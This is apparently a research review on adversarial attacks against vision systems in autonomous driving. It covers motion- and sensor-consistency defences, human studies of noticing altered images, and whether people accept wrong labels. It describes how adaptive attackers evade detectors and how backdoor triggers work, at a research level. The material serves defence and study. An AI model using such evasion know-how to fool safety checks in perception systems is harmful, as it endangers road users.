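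PercepGuard caught more than 99 per cent of attacks that made a car register as a person when the attacker did not know about the check. When the attacker tried to evade it, the detection rate fell to 86 per cent for the largest patches. A version that also used the car's own speed and the object's relative speed caught 99 per cent of these evasive attacks, because a person cannot keep pace with a car on a fast road. That test used simulated driving, so the improvement may not come entirely from the extra information. In another test on the real videos, the attacker could alter everything in view except the sky, and the version without speed information caught only 42 per cent of attacks.

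In experiments with real vehicles, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a reasonable speed for a pedestrian, so the movement matched the false label.

Movement can't distinguish a stop sign from a give-way sign at the junction, since both stand still. Man and colleagues used only a few broad classes and argue that these are enough for safety, because cars, buses and lorries behave alike. They also say that PercepGuard cannot find hidden objects, which have no track to examine. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that covers part of this gap by predicting from earlier motion which objects the lidar should report next. This could reveal an object that disappears halfway through a scene, but not one that the software never detected.

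A newer system also corrects the label. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) computes one set of class probabilities from appearance, P_a, and another from motion, P_m, and measures their conflict:

E = D(P_m ‖ P_a) + D(P_a ‖ P_m)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose an object's appearance suggests it is 90 per cent likely to be a person and 10 per cent likely to be a car. If its movement suggests 80 and 20 per cent, E is about 0.08; if it suggests 10 and 90 per cent, E is about 3.5. When E exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the appearance-based label with the motion-based one.

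The paper reports a correction accuracy of 92.1 per cent on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and 72.4 per cent against attackers who adapt to the defence. Unlike an alarm, automatic correction could replace a correct label with a wrong one. A system that relies on motion could make this mistake with a person on a fast electric scooter, who moves unlike most pedestrians.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's label against estimates of its component parts, and reports that attackers who adapt need perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning about consistency to detect misclassification.

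### Shape, position and other sensors

Pavlitska and colleagues make plausibility checks a safety goal because some outputs are physically impossible, such as floating pedestrians. For less obvious cases, *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) describes a checker that runs alongside a detector that locates cars in 3D from a camera image. The checker fits a typical car shape to each reported car and scores the result against lidar points and the outline in the image. This removed many reported cars that were not there. Such a check only tests what the detector reports, so it cannot catch cars the detector misses.

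A second sensor can reveal both objects the camera software falsely reports and objects it misses. If lidar detects a solid object where the camera software reports an empty road, one of them is wrong. But the disagreement may not show which one, as *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out for cameras and radar. It suggests using predictions from earlier frames as further evidence. Sensors also disagree under natural conditions. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) gives the example of a real obstacle in low light, which lidar detects and the camera misses. A simple check that discarded every object detected by only one sensor would discard this obstacle.

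Road signs are a harder case because only cameras can read them. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes this point and proposes comparing the outputs of two models that process the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that marks the pixels belonging to each object. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes a learned check that compares images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments. This check should detect interference with one camera's image more readily than a sticker on the sign, because every camera sees the sticker.

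Fixed facts about signs may help more at the junction. Man and colleagues mention an earlier system that checks a sign's colour, text and shape, because a stop sign must be an octagon. A give-way sign is a triangle, so a program that measured the outline correctly would reject the false label even if it suited the junction.

### Checks that use language models

*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) compares two scene graphs, which are lists of objects and the relations between them. A large general-purpose model trained on images and text builds one from the camera image, and fixed rules build the other from lidar detections. In one case, an attacker shifts a pedestrian's lidar detection farther from the car. It still lines up with the pedestrian in the camera's view, so comparing positions in the image doesn't reveal the shift, but the relations in the two graphs no longer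 match.

A vision-language model can also check the label itself. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) adapted such models to recognise signs, lanes and vehicles. Under attack, the adapted models' performance fell by less than 8 per cent on average, compared with 33 to 74 per cent for ordinary networks. They also explored running an adapted model in parallel with a car's existing software. Disagreement between the two could expose the false give-way sign, because the second model classifies the sign from its appearance instead of estimating which signs are common at junctions. This check would fail if the same change fooled both models, and Ozbulak and colleagues found many altered photographs that also fooled a second network. The small fall in performance under attack also doesn't show how often the two models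 would disagree about unaltered signs.

Language can instead improve the classifier during training. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, used written descriptions of signs to guide what a classifier learned, then removed the language components before use. Robustness improved by up to 12.5 percentage points against attacks with shadows and 13.2 points against attacks with natural light. The classifier still makes some errors under attack, and it has no separate check to flag them.

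## Whether people notice that an image has been altered

Automated checks flag labels that don't fit the scene, but a person may notice something odd about the picture itself before considering any label. Researchers have tested attack designers' frequent claim that people can't see the changes. People who were looking for changes usually found them, but they also suspected many unaltered images.

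### Three kinds of observer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) recreated 20 published attacks in *Hide and Seek* and applied them to six collections of images: photographs, traffic signs, tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and three sets of digits. Ten attacks add adversarial perturbations to images to mislead an ordinary model. The other ten are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the model beforehand so that a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image, produces a chosen answer.

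The participants were senior and graduate computer-science students at three institutions. They returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements in total. Each questionnaire had 20 items and came in one of three versions:

- With the original: participants saw an unaltered image beside a second image, and said whether the two looked identical. In about one pair in ten they really were identical.
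- With reference images: participants first saw three unaltered images from the same collection, then judged whether each of 20 other images looked benign or suspicious.
- Without references: participants judged 20 images with nothing to compare them with.

| What participants had | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Reference images | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| Neither | 67.9% | 23.70% |

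People without references caught more altered images than people with references did, although Liu and colleagues had expected them to do worst. The paper concludes that the results contradict the common claim that novices who don't know the data easily miss adversarial images. But people without references also flagged nearly twice as many unaltered images, which suggests that they were more inclined to call any image altered.

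### Sensitivity and suspicion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to raise an alarm. It assumes that every image gives the observer some impression of strangeness. Unaltered images vary too, since some are blurred or badly cropped. In the simplest version, their strangeness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Altered images follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, d′, and the observer flags anything above a threshold k. This gives

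hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If z is the inverse of Φ, the two equations combine into

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who can't tell altered images from unaltered ones. For people with reference images, z(0.622) is 0.31 and z(0.1246) is −1.15, so d′ is 1.46. The table gives the results for all three versions. These results are calculated from the overall rates and do not come from the paper.

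| What participants had | Threshold k | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1.62 | 2.33 |
| Reference images | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 1.18 |

People without references were the worst at telling altered images from unaltered ones. They caught more altered images than people with references only because they flagged more images of both kinds. The model predicts that if they had been cautious enough to lower their false-alarm rate to 12.46 per cent, they would have caught about 51 per cent of the altered images, compared with 62 per cent for people with references.

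These figures are rough, partly because they pool very different attacks. With reference images, participants flagged 99.1 per cent of images with a conspicuous square patch, but only 17.8 per cent of images that an attack called WaNet had slightly warped. Using the overall false-alarm rate, d′ is about 3.5 for the patch and 0.2 for the warping, so the average of 1.46 describes neither attack. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person. A stricter analysis would also use a different formula for participants who had the original, because they compared two images while the others judged one.

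The study also provides little evidence about the general public. Liu and colleagues chose computer-science students because such students resemble the administrators who might audit a dataset. Some already knew about attacks on machine learning, and all of them knew they were looking for something wrong, unlike a driver or a passer-by. The researchers also tried to recruit workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They gave up on that sample because, in 200 questionnaires, the workers called pairs "different" about half the time, whether the two images were identical or completely unlike each other.

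### When altered images are rare

Suppose that one image in 10,000 is altered, and that someone with reference images checks all 10,000. They have a 62.2 per cent chance of catching the altered image, and they will also flag about 1,246 of the unaltered ones. The chance that any one alarm is correct is

(0.622 × 0.0001) / (0.622 × 0.0001 + 0.1246 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. With the original to compare, it would be about 1 in 690, and with no references about 1 in 3,500. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12.46 per cent to about 0.006 per cent.

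Participants with reference images took a median of 66 seconds to check 20 images, so checking 10,000 would take about nine hours. Investigating the flagged images would be harder, because more than a thousand would be false alarms and the one altered image might not be among them. Requiring two people to agree would cut the false alarms to about 155 if their mistakes were independent, but the hit rate would fall to 39 per cent. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because some unaltered images look odd to almost everyone.

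Review works much better when there is already a reason for suspicion. If one image in ten is altered, as might be true of a batch from a tampered source, about 36 per cent of the alarms are correct. All these calculations assume that people keep the same threshold however rare altered images are, but someone who had seen thousands of harmless images in a row might well stop flagging the doubtful ones.

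### Which changes people notice

The kind of change made a large difference in the tests by Liu and colleagues:

| Kind of change | Hit rate with the original | Hit rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise that misleads an ordinary model | 62% | 49–61% |
| Faint noise used as a backdoor trigger | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Change to the whole image, such as a colour filter | 73% | about 50% |
| Small patch | 93% | 89–92% |

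Noise used as a backdoor trigger has to be stronger, because the model must learn to treat it as a feature. Patches cover little of the image but alter that part so much that people rarely miss them.

People's ability to notice a change to the whole image depends most on whether they have the original. One attack applies a colour filter of the kind people use on Instagram. Participants with the original noticed the filter 98.6 per cent of the time, but those without it flagged only 33 to 39 per cent of the filtered images. People see such filters every day, so a filtered photograph doesn't look suspicious unless the original is beside it. WaNet's warping was even harder to notice. Without the originals, participants flagged 32.6 per cent of the warped images, but they also flagged 23.7 per cent of unaltered images, so they may have flagged most of the warped ones out of general suspicion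 rather than because they noticed the warping.

How easily people notice a change also depends on the picture. Noise was harder to see in detailed photographs than on simple digits with a clean background, and small patches were harder to spot in larger pictures. Liu and colleagues mention that noise shows up clearly on blue sky and white walls. It would probably also show up on the plain face of a traffic sign, at least close up.

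False alarms varied just as much. In a collection of digits placed on patches of photographs, participants flagged 30.3 per cent of the unaltered images when they had references and 48.8 per cent when they did not. For ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5 per cent in all three versions, though that could still mean up to 550 false alarms in 10,000 unaltered photographs.

### How large a change has to be

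Many attacks limit how far each pixel value can move on its scale from 0 to 255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, each in one unaltered version and four versions with perturbations of different sizes.

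Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They flagged most pictures with changes of 4 steps and more than 80 per cent of those with changes of 8 steps. Many studies of attacks, including the one by Liu and colleagues, use 8 steps as their standard limit. Liu and colleagues also conclude that this limit is too large to go unnoticed. Spotting changes was easier in the survey than it would be in practice, because participants saw examples of altered pictures beforehand and could compare several versions of the same bird.

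An attacker often doesn't need 8 steps. In the same paper, a ResNet50 network with ordinary training classified 73.7 per cent of unaltered bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15 per cent after an attack limited to 1 step. Adversarial training made small changes much less effective. A network trained with its standard form classified 27.8 per cent of the photographs correctly after an attack limited to 1 step, and 4.6 per cent when the limit was 8. Against such a network, an attacker who wants a high success rate has to make changes that people are likely to see. However, this training also reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs to 34.6 per cent.

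Some attacks set no limit on pixel changes and try to make large changes that look natural. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks against an adversarially trained network. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real images and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Typical change | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
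|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Sharper edges, distorted backgrounds | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemAdv | Shifted colours, often greyish | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | Whole picture redrawn | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Altered edges and textures | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Patches of colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Strong recolouring | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the mean ratings for real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. This is stricter than the usual test for a significant difference, because a small study can miss a difference that exists. No attack met the criterion, and the smallest difference was 1.11, for AdvPP.

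The paper says that an attack's success against the network doesn't correlate with how imperceptible it is, but its own figures seem to show a trade-off. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success and how altered the images looked is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The most successful attack was also the most obvious. Six attacks are too few to establish whether the trade-off is real.

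People who rated AdvPP and ACA images also gave lower ratings to the real images. They took about 23 minutes to finish, compared with 18 or 19 for the other attacks. Convincing alterations apparently made them doubt real images too, so an attack that is hard to spot may also cause more false alarms.

### Two questions about a traffic sign

An altered sign can look ordinary because people see the same sign that the software does, in which case nothing has been misclassified. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 121 people two questions: whether there was a real stop sign in the image, and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life.

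The DiffSign attack produces images that software classifies as a traffic sign but that people are meant to take for something else, such as graffiti or an advertisement. The DiffSign study compared it with earlier attacks of the same type, including NDD, which uses an image generator. The study tested NDD with and without the word "STOP" in the picture.

| Image | Saw a real stop sign | Likely in daily life |
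|---|---|---|
| Genuine stop sign | 90% | Not listed |
| SIB, an older attack | 21% | 12% |
| NDD, without the word | 26% | 18% |
| NDD, with the word | 68% | 63% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

NDD with the word "STOP" scores highest on the second question because most people thought its images showed a stop sign. The software also classified them as stop signs when the attack worked. SIB does as well as DiffSign on the first question, but few people thought its images belonged in everyday life. A successful attack of this type needs a low score on the first question and a high score on the second from the same person.

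The two percentages don't show how often that happened. If 79 per cent of people saw no stop sign in the DiffSign images and 41 per cent found them likely in daily life, between 20 and 41 per cent gave both answers. It is also hard to say how far 41 per cent falls short of normal, because there is no score for a genuine sign, and some people might call even a real sign unlikely if it appeared in an unusual photograph.

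In another test, with 100 people, Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs. Without the word "STOP", people recognised the sign in 19 per cent of the images and the software in 82 per cent. Without the shape, the figures were 35 and 62 per cent, and without the colour they were 28 and 69 per cent. People seem to rely mostly on the word, which the software hardly needs, so the software can recognise a stop sign in images where people don't.

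Neither question covers whether people would accept a wrong label from the software. The answers also don't predict how well specialists such as radiologists detect altered images in their own work.

### Why similarity scores are a poor substitute for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use formulas that measure how much an altered image differs from the original. Liu and colleagues compared 24 such measures with their participants' hit rates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations for four of the measures, with signs adjusted so that a positive value means people more often flagged the attacks that changed images more by that measure.

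| Measure | With the original | With references | Without references | With references, noise attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

PSNR is based on the average squared change in pixel values. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from each image.

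All four formulas predict human judgement fairly well when people have the original, because both the judgement and the formulas then depend on comparing two images. Without the original, people judge whether a picture looks normal, which none of the formulas measures. The Instagram filter had the largest average squared change of any attack, yet most people without the original accepted the filtered images. Among attacks that add noise, the correlations stay high, since more noise nearly always looks worse.

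The measures also give little weight to where a change falls. For *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) showed 35 people pairs of photographs for five seconds each. On average, participants called fewer than half of the pairs identical when an attack spread its changes evenly, but more than half when it concentrated them in visually complex regions.

The type of change also affects whether people notice it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) had 598 online workers choose the more realistic image from pairs of real and altered pictures. The workers chose the altered one 49.7 per cent of the time when noise had moved pixels by up to 5 per cent of their range, and 33.2 per cent of the time when it had moved them by up to 35 per cent. They chose recoloured pictures 47.3 per cent of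 the time, even though recolouring moved some pixels by 45 per cent.

Six years later, participants in a study by Fazlija and colleagues rated images from that recolouring attack, cAdv, close to "definitely modified". Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, which probably required larger changes to the images, and their participants could look for longer than the three seconds allowed in the first study. A claim that people can't see an attack may therefore hold only for a particular network and viewing time.

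Fazlija and colleagues also tested automated measures. Overall, these ranked NCF the best of the six attacks, although people had rated its images the most obviously altered. Sample size may explain part of this, because one of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares a whole collection of altered images with the real ones and tends to be larger for small collections. NCF produced about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only about 240. But measures that score one image at a time also did poorly. Even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings. Liu and colleagues found higher correlations partly because they compared averages for whole attacks, which is easier than predicting which individual images people will suspect.

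The AI model GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, detected altered images from some attacks much more reliably than others. It gave negative ratings to 89 to 95 per cent of the altered images from four of the attacks, and positive ratings to 96 per cent of the real images. It detected only 61 per cent of the ACA images and 29 per cent of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but a model used to rate images would need testing against human ratings first.

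## Whether people accept the wrong label

Few researchers who study whether people notice altered pictures have also shown people a picture with its wrong label to test whether they accept the label. In the clearest test, people rejected most of the labels an attack produced but accepted about a fifth of them. Other experiments gave very different results, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

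### Is this label relevant?

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) started with photographs that an image classifier had got wrong and showed each one, with the classifier's label, to five experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers answered yes or no to whether the label was relevant to the image. If at least four of the five said yes, they counted the label as correct. In the figures below, "accepted" labels are those that met this threshold.

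They first tested natural errors by four networks on ImageNet. The last column is calculated from the other two. For ResNet-101, it is (22.69 − 9.47) / 22.69, or 58 per cent.

| Network | Error rate | Error rate without accepted labels | Errors that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% | 43% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% | 58% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% | 44% |
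| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% | 52% |

ResNet-101 is a larger and more accurate version of ResNet-18, but nearly all of its advantage comes from making fewer errors that people reject. These fell from 17.93 per cent of all images with ResNet-18 to 9.47 per cent with ResNet-101. Errors that people accept hardly changed, falling from 13.46 to 13.22 per cent.

Stock and Cisse attacked ResNet-101 on photographs from 20 classes, using an untargeted method that alters an image in up to ten small steps. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31 to 7.96 per cent, and people accepted 22.01 per cent of the resulting wrong labels.

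The 22 per cent figure is a rate for groups of five, and it doesn't translate directly into a rate for one person, because a label counted as rejected even if three of the five said yes. From that figure alone, the average chance that a single person accepted one of these labels could be anywhere from about 18 to 69 per cent.

The figures of 58 and 22 per cent come from different kinds of photographs, so they do not show that people catch attacks more easily than natural errors. The natural errors came from photographs that the network misclassified without an attack, and many of these show several objects. The attack started from photographs that the network had classified correctly, which are probably clearer to people too. The 20 classes may also be easier or harder than the other 980.

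An attacker who chose wrong labels to suit the pictures might get more of them accepted, but the labels in this attack weren't chosen that way, so the study didn't test this. The study also has no false-alarm rate, meaning how often participants reject correct labels, because they judged only labels that disagreed with the dataset. Some participants may have said no readily, even to correct labels.

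### When agreement is a missed error

Stock and Cisse take people's agreement with the network as a sign that it is more accurate than its score suggests. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a network that labels a picture of an airliner "wing" is marked wrong even though the wing is visible. In most of the natural errors they illustrate, the picture does contain the object the network named. They also checked more than 500 answers by hand and found almost no cases in which four or five people had agreed with a false label. Their reading therefore seems largely right for natural errors, and most of the 58 per cent should not count as mistakes.

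They extend this reading to the attacked images. Their main example is a picture of a jeep that the network labelled "ambulance" after the attack. The attack shifted the network's attention to a red cross on the jeep, and because of that cross, someone who calls it an ambulance may well be right.

A faint perturbation can't put a new object into a photograph, so either the new label was already true of the picture before the attack, or it is false and everyone who accepted it missed an error. Someone would have to examine each picture closely to tell which is the case. Stock and Cisse describe such a check only for the natural errors, so an unknown part of the 22 per cent consists of missed errors.

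A true label can also be wrong for the task. If a car's software labels a lorry "wheel", most people would call the label relevant, but the software needs to identify the lorry. Someone who sees a junction with a stop sign could also call "give way" relevant without having misread the sign, because drivers do give way there. A supervisor has to judge whether the label is the right one for the object, which is a narrower question than whether it is relevant.

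### Explanations that make wrong labels convincing

Some systems show which parts of an image led to a label, to help people judge the label. Stock and Cisse tested this with LIME, which divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the network's score for the label changes. It then fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight, and the patches with the largest positive weights become the explanation.

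When the test was repeated three days later, people saw the top eight features instead of the whole picture. They accepted 30.80 per cent of the labels from the attack, up from 22.01 per cent in the first test.

Stock and Cisse found two effects in the pictures that had changed people's minds. In some, such as one that the network had labelled "tripod", the patches drew attention to a real object that people had overlooked. In others, including pictures labelled "torch" and "honeycomb", the patches made the scene ambiguous enough for the label to seem plausible. The paper doesn't say how many pictures were in each group. Stock and Cisse count both effects as a benefit, because both reduce the apparent harm of the attack. For someone who relies on observers to catch errors, only the first is a benefit, because the second makes a false label harder to reject.

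The second effect occurs because LIME picks out the parts of an image that support whatever label the network chose, and there usually are some. If software misread a stop sign as "give way", the explanation might show red and white patches but not the eight-sided outline that contradicts the label. The participants also saw only the patches LIME selected, not the full picture. Outlining the patches on the full picture may mislead people less, because the contrary evidence stays visible.

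### Choosing a label from a list

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network labelled a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of participants did better than chance.

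Across eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone found the same tendency with altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 3D models with misleading textures. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will misclassify images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how the study measured agreement. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. In one experiment, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so chance was one match and two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this method, 88 per cent of participants agreed with the network, but blindfolded participants would have scored about 45 per cent. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images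 on which people chose the network's label:

| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 50% | 74% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 50% | 62% |
| Patterns, with every label in the set | 48 | 2% | 10% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 11% | 16% |
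| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 3D objects with misleading textures | 2 | 50% | 60% |

They then ran new experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depended on. In one, participants chose from four labels for each of ten of the original patterns. When the three alternatives were random, participants picked the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The network classified one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99 per cent confidence, but to participants it looked as much like a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Participants seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels and then guessed among the rest.

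The same would presumably happen with a road sign. Someone who has to choose between "give way" and "horse" for a stop sign will pick "give way", but if "stop" is also an option, they will probably pick that. A real display normally shows only one label, so viewers have to think of the right one themselves.

People can choose a label without believing it. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. The participants who chose "bagel" for the golden blob were reporting a resemblance, because the task gave them no way to say that it wasn't really a bagel. Participants still knew what the altered digits were, and the researchers asked them which other digit the machine had mistaken each one for. These experiments show that people can often make sense of a wrong label once they hear it, but not that they would accept it from a working system.

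Open questions can miss things that people have partly perceived. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) tested garbled voice commands that speech-recognition software can interpret. Nobody in earlier research could write down the words in the commands, but participants in this study could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards, and could answer simple sums hidden in the noise. Someone who hears only "9-1-1" in such a recording may still realise that their phone is about to call emergency services.

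### A glance and a longer look

People accept a wrong label most easily if the picture misleads them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. After each picture, they pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some pictures so that networks would mistake one animal for the other. For comparison, they also flipped the same alterations upside down before adding them to pictures. The flipped alterations were just as strong but hardly affected the networks.

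People made more mistakes when the alterations were the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently for the same results. In another part of the 2018 experiment, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's target more often than chance, so the alterations did more than make the image harder to recognise.

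These changes were large, at 32 steps or more in pixel value, and people usually notice changes of 8. The researchers chose a size that would not generally change the answer of someone with unlimited time. They suggest longer viewing may protect people because it gives the brain time to send signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The networks in the study process each image in one direction only.

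Veerabadran and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later tested people without a time limit. People telling cats from dogs made mistakes 13.5 per cent of the time on images with the large changes, compared with 8.9 per cent on the control images. The researchers concede that the changes may simply have hidden useful parts of the animals.

The researchers therefore tested changes of 2 to 16 steps with a less direct question. They showed participants two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, altered towards two different classes, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. With changes of 2 steps, participants chose the version that the attack predicted in 52 per cent of trials, where chance is 50. A neural network that had not been used to design the changes chose the predicted version in 85.3 per cent. When participants had to classify a single altered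 image, they made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. The changes do affect people's judgements, but far too weakly to make them accept the wrong label.

Attacks designed on more robust networks may have a stronger effect on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes found with such networks can strongly alter the category that people see, whereas changes found with ordinary networks do not. If a network is trained to resist attacks, the ones that still work on it could therefore be the most likely to mislead the person checking it. The label "dog" is arguably correct for an altered image that people see as a dog, but it would still mislead a car, because the object in front of the camera has not changed.

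### What people expect to see

Zhou and Firestone note that earlier vision research found that labels and context help people recognise objects, particularly when the image is ambiguous or of poor quality. This is normally useful, but it also means that people need less visual evidence to accept a false label that fits the context.

Probability theory gives a simple model of this. To decide between two labels, an ideal observer would combine what they see with what they expect:

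odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the object would be to look this way under one label than under the other. Suppose a driver sees a distant, blurred stop sign whose appearance is three times as likely for a stop sign as for a give-way sign. If give-way signs are five times as common at such junctions, the odds of "stop" against "give way" are 1 to 5 before looking and 3 to 5 afterwards, so "give way" is still the better guess. "Horse" would be a poor guess, because a horse would almost never look like this and horses are rare at junctions.

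As the car gets closer, the outline of the sign becomes clear. If the evidence now favours "stop" by 1,000 to 1, the overall odds for "stop" are 200 to 1 and expectation hardly matters. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a wrong label that fits the scene is most dangerous when the view is poor or brief.

The model may also explain why such a label draws less scrutiny. People usually look again when something seems doubtful, as the label "horse" would, but "give way" matches what the driver already expected and so gives no reason to check. The label on the display may also strengthen that expectation before the driver has seen the sign properly.

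People don't always notice a poor fit. The 2018 paper on briefly shown images cites an experiment by Eckstein and colleagues in which people often missed giant objects in scenes, while neural networks did not. People apparently search for objects of the expected size and can overlook one that is far too big.

### Whether newer models make more human mistakes

If a person would make the same mistake as the software, they have no reason to reject its label. Researchers measure how far mistakes coincide with a number called error consistency:

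κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which a person and a model are either both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. If each is right on 80 per cent of images, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If c_obs is 0.78, κ is then about 0.31. κ is 0 when their mistakes coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always fail on the same images.

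In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared 19 people with a large set of models on pictures with unusual distortions, such as mosaics made of other photographs. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, the same range earlier research had found for older models. The researchers conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Models' greater accuracy also makes an observer's objections less reliable. When stickers were placed over the picture, the best model was far more accurate than the best person, so someone who disagreed with it would usually have been wrong.

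Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong label a person or a model gives. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measured how often a person and a model choose the same label when both are wrong. They sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them and compared three families of models. Vision-language models made the most human-like mistakes overall, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

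Several models agreed with people on wrong labels almost as much as people agreed with each other, but only on mildly distorted pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "false leads": a distortion that hides the true class can also suggest a particular wrong one, and some false leads mislead both people and models. False leads became less common as the distortions grew more severe. The study used distortions rather than attacks, and its vision-language models were CLIP-type, which are older and simpler than the models that now write descriptions of images.

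*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers ten years of models that write descriptions of pictures. It scored how closely each description resembled one written by a person, and the average was 0.71 when the model had made no identified error. Missing, misnaming or inventing an object lowered the score most. The score fell least, to 0.56, when a model relied on different parts of the picture than people do. This was the only type of error that remained statistically significant in the newer multimodal models. If that result holds more widely, the remaining errors are the ones that change a description least, and a reader who can't see the picture would be unlikely to notice them.

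Safety researchers often worry most about implausible errors, the kind a person would rarely make. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) separates these "non-human" errors from human-like ones and aims to correct them. That is sensible if non-human errors do the most harm or destroy trust in the system, but observers are also most likely to catch them.

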